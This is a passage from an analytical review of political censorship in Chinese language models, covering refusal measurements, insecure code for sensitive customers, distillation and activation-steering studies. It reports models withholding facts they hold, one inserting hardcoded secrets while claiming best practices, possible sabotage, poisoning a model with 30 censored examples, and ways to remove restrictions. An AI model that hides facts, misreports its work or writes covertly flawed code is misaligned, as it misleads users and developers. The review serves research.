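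The script may also have affected the results, as Ko suggests. Ko's Chinese questions used Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan, and Huang and colleagues found much less propaganda in R1's answers in that script than in Simplified characters. A user writing in Simplified characters might therefore get worse answers than Ko's Chinese scores suggest, and DeepSeek Chat's apparent advantage in Chinese could disappear.

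R1 and Qwen3 Max failed every question in English. The China Media Project also observed R1 giving official answers about territorial claims in English. For some questions, Qwen3 Max returned an error instead of an answer, which suggests a service filter.

### Removing the politics from a request

A language model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation, and uses them to compute its response. Researchers can also change this representation while keeping the prompt's wording the same. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to delete the political part of the representation to learn whether models refuse sensitive prompts because the prompts are harmful or because they are political.

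The researchers first collected 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 harmful prompts on non-political taboo subjects. They then used LEACE, a mathematical technique, to find and remove the difference between the two groups' representations, so that a simple classifier could only guess which group a prompt came from. Ideally, this leaves the rest of a prompt's meaning intact, including whatever makes it harmful.

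On their main set of 3,600 political prompts, this reduced the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 15%, and that of OLMo 7B, another American model, from 21% to 9%. Political content therefore seems to have caused many of these refusals. The procedure may also have damaged the models. LlamaGuard 3, a Meta model that checks text for safety, stopped producing usable output after the same treatment.

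Yadav and colleagues tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba with a cruder method instead of the erasure. They replaced each prompt with the question "Can you answer questions about...?", completed with the prompt's topics. Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39% of the original prompts and 5% of the replacements. For a DeepSeek model distilled from R1, the rates were 26% and 12%, and for GPT-4o, 37% and 7%.

Yadav and colleagues interpret the remaining refusals as censorship. But the replacement prompt removes far more than political intent, because it no longer asks the model to do anything. A model that can answer some questions about Tibet can truthfully say so and still refuse others. Qwen's 5% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that it would answer actual requests. The finding most relevant to Chinese models is that the seven models as a group refused prompts about China and Russia most often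 and prompts about the United States and France least often. The extra caution about China that Liu and colleagues found in American models in 2026 evidently isn't limited to the requests they used.

### Politically sensitive customers and insecure code

Many companies use Chinese models to write software and never ask them about politics. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political restrictions can affect this work too by asking DeepSeek-R1 to write code and changing only the description of the customer. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests on R1's published weights, without DeepSeek's app or service filters.

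R1 received a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user's request. The plain version told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The other versions added a customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model in the study attempted every combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 system prompts five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. Another AI model rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated, it correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

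R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain prompt and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounds this relative increase of 43% up to "almost 50%" and, in its introduction, "up to 50%". Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also led to less secure code.

The Tibet figure represents 68 of 250 answers. If the plain prompt also produced 250 answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if Tibet had been the only customer tested. But with 120 additions to the prompt, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't report correcting for this. The customers CrowdStrike singles out are ones that China's government treats as sensitive, which favours a real effect because chance would not be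 expected to produce that pattern.

In one CrowdStrike example, R1 wrote a secure program for handling PayPal payments when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet as the customer, R1 wrote a program that had secret values directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely, and was not valid PHP, the language CrowdStrike had asked for. R1's response still included the claim that the program followed PayPal's best practices.

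In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built one with a working sign-up form but no real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's pages. Every repetition had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had some flaws, but much milder ones. The Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive details, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one.

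The refusals are the clearest result. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, sometimes after a remark that the group was sensitive, but its answer was a one-line apology. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the refusals. A developer who serves such a group would notice a refusal immediately, but could release a program without noticing that it lacks a login check.

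### Code for the American government

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test in May 2026 with newer models, comparing four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). When Booz Allen stated in the system prompt that the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. Kimi's didn't change, the other two Chinese models' scores rose by 5% and 20%, and Claude's fell by 18%.

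The 130% is a change in a composite score, so it does not mean that 130% more programs were unsafe. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* describes 3,389 test runs, but only 1,016 received a vulnerability score, and those were divided among five models and many prompts. Booz Allen published the increases without margins of error. A 5% rise could easily be noise, but Booz Allen counts it in concluding that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government.

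The headline figure also compares requests that name an American agency as the customer with requests that name no customer. A model that wrote worse code for any government would produce the same result. It might write worse code because it attempts a more elaborate program and makes more mistakes.

A vulnerability score for another government's agency would show whether this is what happened. Booz Allen's appendix lists a Chinese central government agency among the customers the company tested, but gives no score for it.

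Booz Allen tested refusals with a better control. It asked models for software to help US agencies with matters sensitive to Beijing, such as detecting a Chinese hacking group, and for equivalent software directed at Russia. A model that refuses all military or intelligence work would refuse both requests. According to Booz Allen, every Chinese model it tested accepted the request about Russia and refused the one about China "in all cases".

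This contradicts its own numbers, which show average refusal rates for the tasks about China ranging from 2% to 80% across the five models, so no model refused every time. The appendix also describes each prompt as having two versions but lists 11 about China and nine about Russia. The two without a Russian counterpart, about a platform for Chinese whistleblowers and a communications app for Uyghurs abroad, are probably among the most politically sensitive. Booz Allen prints the whistleblower prompt as the example with its chart. The mirrored design is sound, but a reader would need the results for the nine pairs to judge how selective the models were.

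Some of the refusals may not be political. MiniMax's reasoning about a request for air-defence software included a rule against assisting with "military or warfare activities", which could have come from any developer's safety policy. DeepSeek V4-Pro's reasoning about a Falun Gong customer is stronger evidence of political influence, because it included the group's ban in China as a reason to decline.

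### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that a Chinese developer would train a model to write insecure code for particular customers, though this is possible in principle. It suggests "emergent misalignment" as a possible explanation, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. If R1's training taught it to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something negative, their names might make it behave worse in general, including by writing careless code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

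The flaws look more like carelessness than sabotage. A program that isn't valid PHP fails the first time someone runs it, so a spy couldn't use it. Booz Allen found no backdoors (hidden ways into a program) and concedes that "we do not have proof" that the flaws are intentional. A common government instruction would also not easily explain the differences between companies, since Kimi's code was no worse for an American agency. But a competent saboteur would try to make flaws look like mistakes, so none of this rules out intent in a particular model.

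A model that starts to refuse but then complies could also produce bad code. In the air-defence example, MiniMax's reasoning considered refusing, but the model wrote the program anyway. The program was buggier than MiniMax's normal work and tried to load six software components that didn't exist. If this is common, the insecure code and the refusals have the same cause. One test would be whether American models write worse code for customers they tend to refuse. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its test customers, which would be a good case to check, but it reports no result for it.

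Neither kind of side effect readily explains why Qwen3-Coder would write worse code for a US federal agency, since no Chinese content rule forbids helping one. Hostility to the United States in the training text could conceivably be the cause, since Huang and colleagues found anti-American remarks in R1's answers, but nobody has linked such hostility to the worse code.

Both companies have something to gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen works for the US government, advertises its ability to test foreign models, and uses its report to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Public statements can also be stronger than the research. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, called the problem a serious supply chain threat in the Australian publication Cyber Daily, but his company's report stresses that the sensitive words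 make code less secure only on average.

Booz Allen's study comes closest to replicating CrowdStrike's. It uses the same system prompt with similar customers, and its tasks also include a PayPal program in PHP. But Booz Allen tested DeepSeek V4-Pro instead of R1, and for customers such as Taiwanese independence groups it reports that some models refused or wrote "noticeably more vulnerable code" without giving figures. Its main finding concerns American government customers, whom CrowdStrike did not single out as a problem for R1. Both studies found that describing the customer can change the quality of a Chinese model's code, but neither confirms the other's figures for any particular customer.

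Other researchers could check the Tibet result without CrowdStrike's help, since R1's weights are public and the report gives the wording of the system prompt. They would need about 410 independent answers with the Tibetan customer and 410 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%.

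## Tests of downloaded, distilled and further-trained copies

Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can check whether its political restrictions come from the model or from DeepSeek's servers. In early 2025, people who tried this reached opposite conclusions. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app displayed information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and suggested changing the subject. An eight-billion-parameter version that Meyer ran on a MacBook answered questions about the massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs. But it declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad, although it answered the same question about Donald Trump. In February, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) stated more broadly that censorship "appears not to be present when the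 model is run locally".

TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally* disputed this. TechCrunch tested a copy on the servers of Groq, an American company. The model answered a question about the 1970 Kent State shootings, in which National Guard soldiers killed four students in Ohio, but replied "I cannot answer" when asked about Tiananmen Square. TechCrunch also cited a Wired investigation that found restrictions both in DeepSeek's app and in the model's training.

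Both sides may have reported their results accurately, because they may have tested different models. R1 is far too large for a laptop. Meyer used one of DeepSeek's small distilled models, a Meta Llama model trained further on R1's output. TechCrunch identified its copy only as a version of DeepSeek. A fair test would ask the same question of the same weights on DeepSeek's service and on a computer that DeepSeek doesn't control.

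### Filters on DeepSeek's website

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured the filters on five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They put 80 questions to each service in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, asking each version five times, and decrypted the traffic between the browser and each company's servers. DeepSeek's filter sends its own error code, so they could tell a block from a refusal written by the model.

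DeepSeek's website, which was running V3 in these tests, blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once. Sometimes the filter acted before the model wrote anything. In 62% of blocks, it stopped an answer already reaching the user, after the browser had received, on average, almost the whole text. This probably explains the disappearing paragraphs that Meyer saw. Even "Who is the leader of China?" triggered the filter consistently, presumably because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. Language made little difference, with the filter blocking 35% of questions in English and 38% in each Chinese script.

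R1 also refused requests when CrowdStrike ran its weights without DeepSeek's service, so the restrictions are in the weights as well as in the service's strict filter. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly describes R1's censorship as neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor permanent.

### How often R1 censors political questions

Naseh and colleagues made the most extensive measurements of R1 and its relatives. They call an answer censored if it is a refusal or a template answer. For their main set of questions, they used 1,965 articles removed from the Chinese internet to choose 96 topics. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these topics, and others came from large collections of Reddit and Twitter posts. The researchers removed questions that any of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

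This selection guarantees R1 a rate of 100%, but the set still gives some indication of the real rate. GPT-4o wrote 10.3% of the questions in it, or about 1,030, so R1 must have censored at least 88% of the original 1,164.

A separate set of questions gives a better estimate because the researchers kept those R1 answered as well as those it censored. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 questions that an ordinary user might ask about each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics, and more than 90% on 86. The lowest rates they list are 76.7% for the Dalai Lama, 73.3% for both smog and the Lei Yang case, and 66.7% for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to a famine. If no topic scored lower, the rate for all 2,880 questions must be between about 95% and 98%.

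That is far above the 36% that Pan and Xu reported for a DeepSeek model, but they counted only short refusals, not template answers. The result is harder to reconcile with SpeechMap's data, in which R1 was fairly open in English. The two projects used different questions and may have run R1 with different settings.

Naseh and colleagues say they used published weights throughout, but they don't name R1's host. They ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the distilled models on graphics processors. A filter at R1's host could have added to the 95%, but it is unlikely to account for much of it, because the censored answers have R1's usual empty reasoning followed by a statement that fits the topic. A simple filter would be more likely to return an error or the same apology each time.

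### Other languages and other tasks

GPT-4o also translated all 10,030 questions. R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. These rates can't be fairly compared with the English rate, because the researchers chose the questions based on R1's English answers. If they had chosen questions that R1 censored in Farsi, the Farsi rate would have been 100% and the English rate might have been lower.

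Naseh and colleagues suggest that the differences in censorship rates between the three translations reflect how much attention each language received in R1's training. Even in Farsi, which Chinese regulators have little reason to test, R1 censored more than 6,000 answers. It seems to have learned to react to the subject of a question as well as to particular phrases in Chinese or English.

Censorship also depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise and translate their English translations of the deleted articles, as well as 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship in either task, though a summary can leave out facts without looking censored. A company that uses a downloaded copy of R1 to summarise news might not notice the censorship until a customer asks a direct question.

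### R1's relatives

Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 English questions to several related models, and to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba:

| Model | Censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen (four sizes) | 0.26% to 0.30% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.25% |
| R1 distilled into Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.15% |
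| QwQ-32B | 0.13% (clear refusals only) |

The table uses questions chosen because R1 censored them, so almost any model will look more open than R1. It shows how much of R1's censorship each model shares, not how restricted each model is in general.

V3 shares R1's base model but gave uncensored answers to about 87% of the questions that R1 censored. This is further evidence that most of R1's censorship came from its own post-training. V3 refused outright only 48 times, mostly on questions about Tiananmen Square.

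QwQ-32B refused 13 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it locally. They found Alibaba's website for the same model much stricter but give no count. This is the clearest case of a restriction that comes mostly from the service, but it doesn't show that Qwen weights are generally unrestricted. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports 74% censorship for the open-weight Qwen3-8B on an adversarial set of prompts about subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. Several of Alibaba's hosted models returned too many errors to be tested, which suggests a further filter.

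The distilled models kept almost none of R1's political restrictions. Distillation trains one model on another's answers to questions the developer chooses. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples. If most were about mathematics, logic and code, the smaller models were trained on few of R1's political answers. They also started from Alibaba's and Meta's weights, so their political answers would mostly stay as those companies had left them.

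The few censored answers that remain mostly concern Tiananmen Square. In one, the model's only reasoning was to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1, and its answer was R1's standard apology. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers got into the distillation data. But they tested these models only in English. In SpeechMap's early test, Qwen 2.5 answered far fewer sensitive questions in Chinese than in English, and a distilled version could have kept that difference.

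### Conflicting results for the distilled models

Two other studies did find restrictions in the distilled models. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, searched for subjects that the 70-billion-parameter Llama version refuses. They had the model write and respond to six requests for each term the search produced, and counted a term as refused if the model failed to cooperate at least half the time. The model refused terms in all 11 groups of China-sensitive topics, including human rights, protests and Covid-19, while the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B refused none. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, also report that models distilled from R1 cut off their reasoning on sensitive topics.

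For the same Llama version, Naseh and colleagues found only about 15 censored answers in 10,030. Rager and colleagues measured something different. They looked for refusals, and a single refused term could be enough to mark a whole group, so a model could refuse a term in every group and still answer most ordinary questions. But if most of the 15 censored answers concerned Tiananmen Square, hardly any can have been about human rights or Covid-19, so differences in wording or settings probably contributed too. Running both sets of questions on one copy of the model would show how much those differences matter.

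Meyer's MacBook test is consistent with either result. In the test's only refusal, a Llama model declined to answer a question about Xi Jinping but answered the same question about an American president, so it may well have learned the refusal from R1's examples.

### Thirty answers about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also tested whether distillation passes on censorship when the training examples contain it. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples, plus up to 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's template answers. They then asked the model 200 other questions about Taiwan. With 10 added examples, it censored 82% of its answers, and with 30, it censored 95.5% (191 of 200). When 10 added examples all used the same short refusal instead of R1's templates, it censored 98.5%.

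The model's scores on standard tests gave little sign of the change:

| Test | 1,000 examples only | With 30 Taiwan answers added |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 41.9% | 43.4% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.6% | 81.2% |

The model solved one more AIME problem out of 30 and 17 fewer MATH-500 problems out of 500, a drop that could easily be chance. But as Naseh and colleagues added more Taiwan answers, the model also censored more questions on other political topics. It more often answered ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first.

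A hypothetical company in Seoul wants a small model for tax advice. It has R1 solve 1,000 tax problems and trains a Llama model on the solutions. Neither the problems nor the solutions mention Taiwan's status, so the Llama model will probably talk about Taiwan as it did before. The company later adds 30 customer questions about Taiwan to the training data, with answers from R1 that nobody reads closely. The retrained model may now recite Beijing's position whenever Taiwan comes up, while its tax advice stays as good as before. A test of tax knowledge wouldn't reveal this unintended change.

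The experiment covers one subject and one small model. Alibaba made that model, and its earlier training may have made the Taiwan answers easier to learn, so the effect on Llama could be weaker. It is also unclear whether the number of censored examples matters or their share of the training examples. The experiment used 30 censored examples out of 1,030, or 2.9%, and the same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would be about 23,000. If the share matters, a few dozen stray answers about Tiananmen Square would have had little effect on the models DeepSeek released, which is consistent with their low rates.

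### Ordinary derivatives

Later papers have sometimes overstated these results. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites Naseh and colleagues for the claim that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it". That is not generally true of the six distilled models DeepSeek released, which gave uncensored answers to at least 99.7% of the questions. Naseh and colleagues conclude that distillation can transfer the censorship imperfectly, but their evidence comes mainly from the Taiwan experiment, in which they deliberately added the censored answers.

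*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* claims more broadly that restrictions in the weights "accompany every downstream copy, fine-tune, and deployment". Exact copies do keep them, but further training can weaken or remove the restrictions a fine-tune starts with. Perplexity's R1 1776, a version of R1 trained to remove the restrictions, censored none of the 10,030 questions.

Most derivatives are made for more ordinary purposes, such as improving the model's Korean, working with medical records or handling customer service, and very few published tests cover them. In late 2025, Yadav and colleagues still listed the effect of distillation on refusals as a question for future work. The number of Qwen derivatives that keep its political restrictions is unknown. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by asking a derivative and its parent the same questions in Chinese and English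 and comparing the answers.

Political censorship in a further-trained copy of Qwen may depend heavily on which version the developer starts from. Alibaba publishes Qwen2.5 as a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and as an instruct model, which has also had post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base model to match the instruct model's internal activity on harmless prompts. After this training, the two models also matched on other subjects but still differed sharply on politically sensitive prompts about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference.

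This suggests that Alibaba's post-training added much of the restriction, so a derivative of the base model might avoid it. But the experiment did not test any derivatives. A developer who trains the instruct model on customer-service conversations starts with the restriction in place, and those conversations are unlikely to teach the model to answer questions about Tiananmen Square.

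## Evidence from inside the models

A model that doesn't describe the Tiananmen Square crackdown may have learned the facts but not state them, or it may never have learned them. If it has learned them, a developer building on the model can train it to state them without having to supply the facts. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, explains that a model can't produce information missing from its first stage of training unless someone adds it later, through further training or in the prompt.

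R1's reasoning sometimes contained keywords that its answers left out, which was early evidence that it was withholding information. But many models don't write out their reasoning, and R1's is often empty on politically sensitive subjects. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers that a model computes before it writes anything.

### Activations and directions

In their experiment, Yadav and colleagues edited activations, the numbers that make up a model's internal representation of a prompt. Unlike weights, activations change with every prompt. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

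To find a direction for political sensitivity, researchers average the activations for a group of sensitive prompts, do the same for similar harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. In a toy model with only three numbers per list, sensitive prompts might average (5, 2, 1) and harmless ones (1, 2, 1). The difference is (4, 0, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first number. In a real model it mixes thousands of numbers. If *h* is the list for a new prompt and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the prompt's score is

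$$s = h \cdot v$$

and a high score means that the prompt resembles the sensitive ones. The method relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, which Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also adopt. A direction that separates two groups of prompts may still have no effect on the answers. To find out, researchers change the activations along that direction while the model is answering.

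### Recognising a topic and deciding how to respond

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Greg Frank of MACE AI examined nine open-weight models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters: four Qwen models, two GLM models, MiniCPM4.1, a small model distilled from R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini as a non-Chinese comparison. Frank trained a simple classifier to tell 24 sensitive prompts from 24 harmless ones using only a model's activations. The classifier was right every time for every model, but it could also separate prompts about food from prompts about technology, and even prompts labelled at random. With only 48 prompts and thousands of activation values for each, some combination of values will fit almost any labels.

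In a better test, Frank trained the classifier on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. Its accuracy was 94% to 100% across the eight models, compared with about 50% with random labels. A classifier trained without prompts about Tibet can identify them only if their activations resemble those for topics it was trained on, such as Tiananmen Square or Hong Kong. The models therefore seem to have a general category for subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The exact percentages are unreliable because some topics had only two test prompts.

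The models responded to these subjects very differently. Human raters read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and could put an answer in more than one category:

| Model | Topic recognised | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 3% | 94% | 12% |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 0% | 78% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 88% | 0% | 3% |
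| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 34% | 9% | 59% |

Frank uses "detection" for the recognition and "routing" for the learned link between recognition and a type of answer. Detection hardly differs between these models, so it can't explain why GLM-4-9B gives facts where Qwen2.5-7B gives propaganda.

Naseh and colleagues tested distilled models only in English and found that they censored almost nothing. The table also shows that in Chinese, the 7-billion-parameter version, which DeepSeek built from a Qwen model, answers much as Qwen does.

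Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. It detected the sensitive prompts but refused none in English and about 6% in Chinese. This evidence is limited because Frank reports only Yi's refusals, and Yi could have given the official account without refusing. GLM-Z1-9B is a simpler example of withholding. Using the same weights, it answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail but refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese.

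### Removing the political direction

Frank then removed the political direction from the activations of four models while they answered. He reports that this ended the censorship in all four, and that GLM-4-9B, the distilled model and Phi-4-mini then answered accurately. His figures support a weaker conclusion. Across these three models, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. Phi-4-mini isn't Chinese, and GLM-4-9B was already mostly accurate. Only the distilled model was heavily restricted beforehand, and the published table doesn't report its answers separately. The experiment does show that removing the direction did little damage, since none of the three models replaced one historical event with another.

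Qwen3-8B, by contrast, stopped refusing but began to give false accounts of history. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers Campaign, in which Mao invited criticism and then punished the critics. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% lost the topic and 19% were incoherent. Only 1% were accurate. Frank reports 72% for wrong events and dates, but that figure matches his table only if it also includes the answers that lost the topic.

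Frank's explanation is that in Qwen3-8B the political direction carries facts about the event as well as the signal to restrict the answer, so that removing it deletes both. The force of the intervention may also have contributed. If α is its strength, the prompt's score changes from *s* to

$$s' = (1-\alpha)\,s$$

Frank used strengths from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B, where a strength of 1 would delete the signal exactly. The 96 answers come from this whole range. At 8, the score becomes −7 times its original value, which pushes the model far past neutral, possibly into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. But strength alone probably doesn't fully explain why answers described the wrong event. When Frank removed a different direction from Qwen3-8B, one associated with refusing harmful requests, none of the 48 answers did so.

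As controls, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality and a random direction, at six layers in each of five models. If any disturbance were enough to stop refusals, these removals would have stopped them. In Qwen3-8B, they changed the refusal rate of 23.6% by at most 2.8 percentage points. The controls are much less informative for the other models, which rarely refused. The distilled model refused two of 48 prompts, and one control changed that number by two.

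Even in Qwen3-8B, the result depends on which prompts define the direction. A direction based on questions about Tiananmen Square ended refusals on that subject, but a broader one based on eight topics lowered the overall refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

In a follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition into refusal. The model has 1,152 attention heads, which pass information between tokens. The strongest of ten shortlisted heads accounted for about 1% of the difference Frank measured between sensitive and harmless prompts, although five of the six later heads he tested partly depended on it. The decision to refuse is apparently spread across much of the model, with no single part that an engineer could disable to stop it.

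### Facts that Qwen models both state and deny

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested whether Qwen models contain the facts they deny. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Xi Jinping, and chose 90 for the test from those Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They compiled a list of more than 1,500 facts by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and another model check the facts in its answers. Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times, and an AI grader recorded which facts each answer stated or contradicted.

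A single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45% of the facts on average. Across ten answers, 69% of the facts appeared more often than they were contradicted. A specific fact that appears in one answer but not the next is unlikely to be missing from the weights. The model also flagged 81% of its own untruthful answers as inaccurate, and only 8% of its truthful ones, when the researchers presented them as another model's work and asked whether they were accurate.

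The strongest evidence comes from honesty training. Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on examples in which an AI system answers honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admits that it deceived someone earlier. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects. These were the results over ten answers:

| Model | Facts stated, before | Facts stated, after | Facts contradicted, before | Facts contradicted, after |
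|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 73% | 44% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 77% | 22% | 17% |

The training could not have taught the models these facts, so the models must already have contained them. The facts did not come from a Western model either, because the training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves.

Training on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made them less truthful. Little evidence is available on ordinary derivatives, but these results suggest that a developer can weaken the restrictions without trying to, and that the effect depends partly on who wrote the training answers.

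### Three larger models

Casademunt and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. These models were too large for the researchers to retrain, so they compared different ways of asking. In one, 16 unrelated factual questions with correct answers came before the sensitive question. In another, the model had to continue a document that contrasts a "censored Chinese AI" with an unbiased one. The table shows the share of facts each model stated over ten answers:

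| Model | Asked normally | After 16 factual answers | Continuing the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

The document makes it obvious that the expected answer is critical of China, so a model might score well by guessing what critics would allege. The 16 factual questions contain no such hint, and R1-0528 did even better on them.

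The researchers' online summary of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* includes examples of the documents R1-0528 produced. The model often added further, invented pairs of censored and uncensored answers. In one document, it used R1's stock apology for questions about Tiananmen Square as its example of censorship, then wrote that the military had "violently suppressed pro-democracy protests". The model evidently contains both the facts and the official response, and can identify that response as censorship.

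### Withheld facts and missing facts

Models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training. If a developer had filtered the facts about Tiananmen Square out of the pretraining text, honesty training on other subjects could not recover them. Any facts that it does recover must have been in that text. This suggests that the restriction comes from post-training, as did the contrast between R1 and R1-0528.

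*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers further, though modest, evidence from a comparison of Qwen2.5's base and instruct models. The difference between the two models on sensitive Chinese topics was 4.3 standard deviations above its level on ordinary prompts. For an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, it was only 1.8. The researchers stress that such a comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

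State media in the training text could also lead a model that has the facts to repeat the official account in Chinese, but would be unlikely to make the model give a stock apology.

Qwen3-8B's invented Pearl Harbor answers probably reflect damage from Frank's intervention more than missing knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the same model's activations for patterns that Llama 3.1 8B lacked, and found one that tracked agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen3-8B normally refused their question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the pattern and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Their systematic test, on 30 prompts, rated ideology and coherence but not factual accuracy, so it doesn't show how much factual knowledge Qwen3-8B has.

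Casademunt and colleagues observed a milder case in a published version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking whose weights someone had edited to stop it from refusing. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but responses containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The edit made the model answer more questions, but the share of its answers containing a falsehood hardly changed, from about 55% to 58% excluding refusals. Honesty training got the original model to state far more of the facts, so many of these falsehoods concerned facts the model had learned. Refusing and giving false answers therefore seem to be partly separate behaviors.

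Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken also switched off the pattern that makes OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. The model then usually made up a text instead of reciting the real one, presumably because it had never memorised most of it. A correct answer under any conditions therefore shows that a model has the fact, but an invented answer doesn't show whether the fact is missing.

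The tests are also biased towards finding knowledge, because they cover famous subjects. Casademunt and colleagues asked for well-known aspects of each topic, and counted a fact only if it appeared at least three times in GPT-4.1-mini's 20 answers. Such facts appear in many foreign texts, so they would be hard to filter out completely. A local strike or a little-known dissident may appear in only a few Chinese pages, which censors may have deleted before any developer collected them. Researchers could look for such gaps by asking Qwen and a non-Chinese model of similar size about obscure events. If honesty training brought out the facts in the other model but not in Qwen, the likely cause would be text missing from Qwen's training data.

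## Modified versions with the political restrictions removed

If R1 learned what happened at Tiananmen Square but withholds it, further training should be able to bring the facts out. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, tried this soon after DeepSeek published R1. It released its version, R1 1776, on February 18, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. The name presumably refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, Perplexity claims to have removed "Chinese Communist Party censorship" and promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

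### How Perplexity retrained R1

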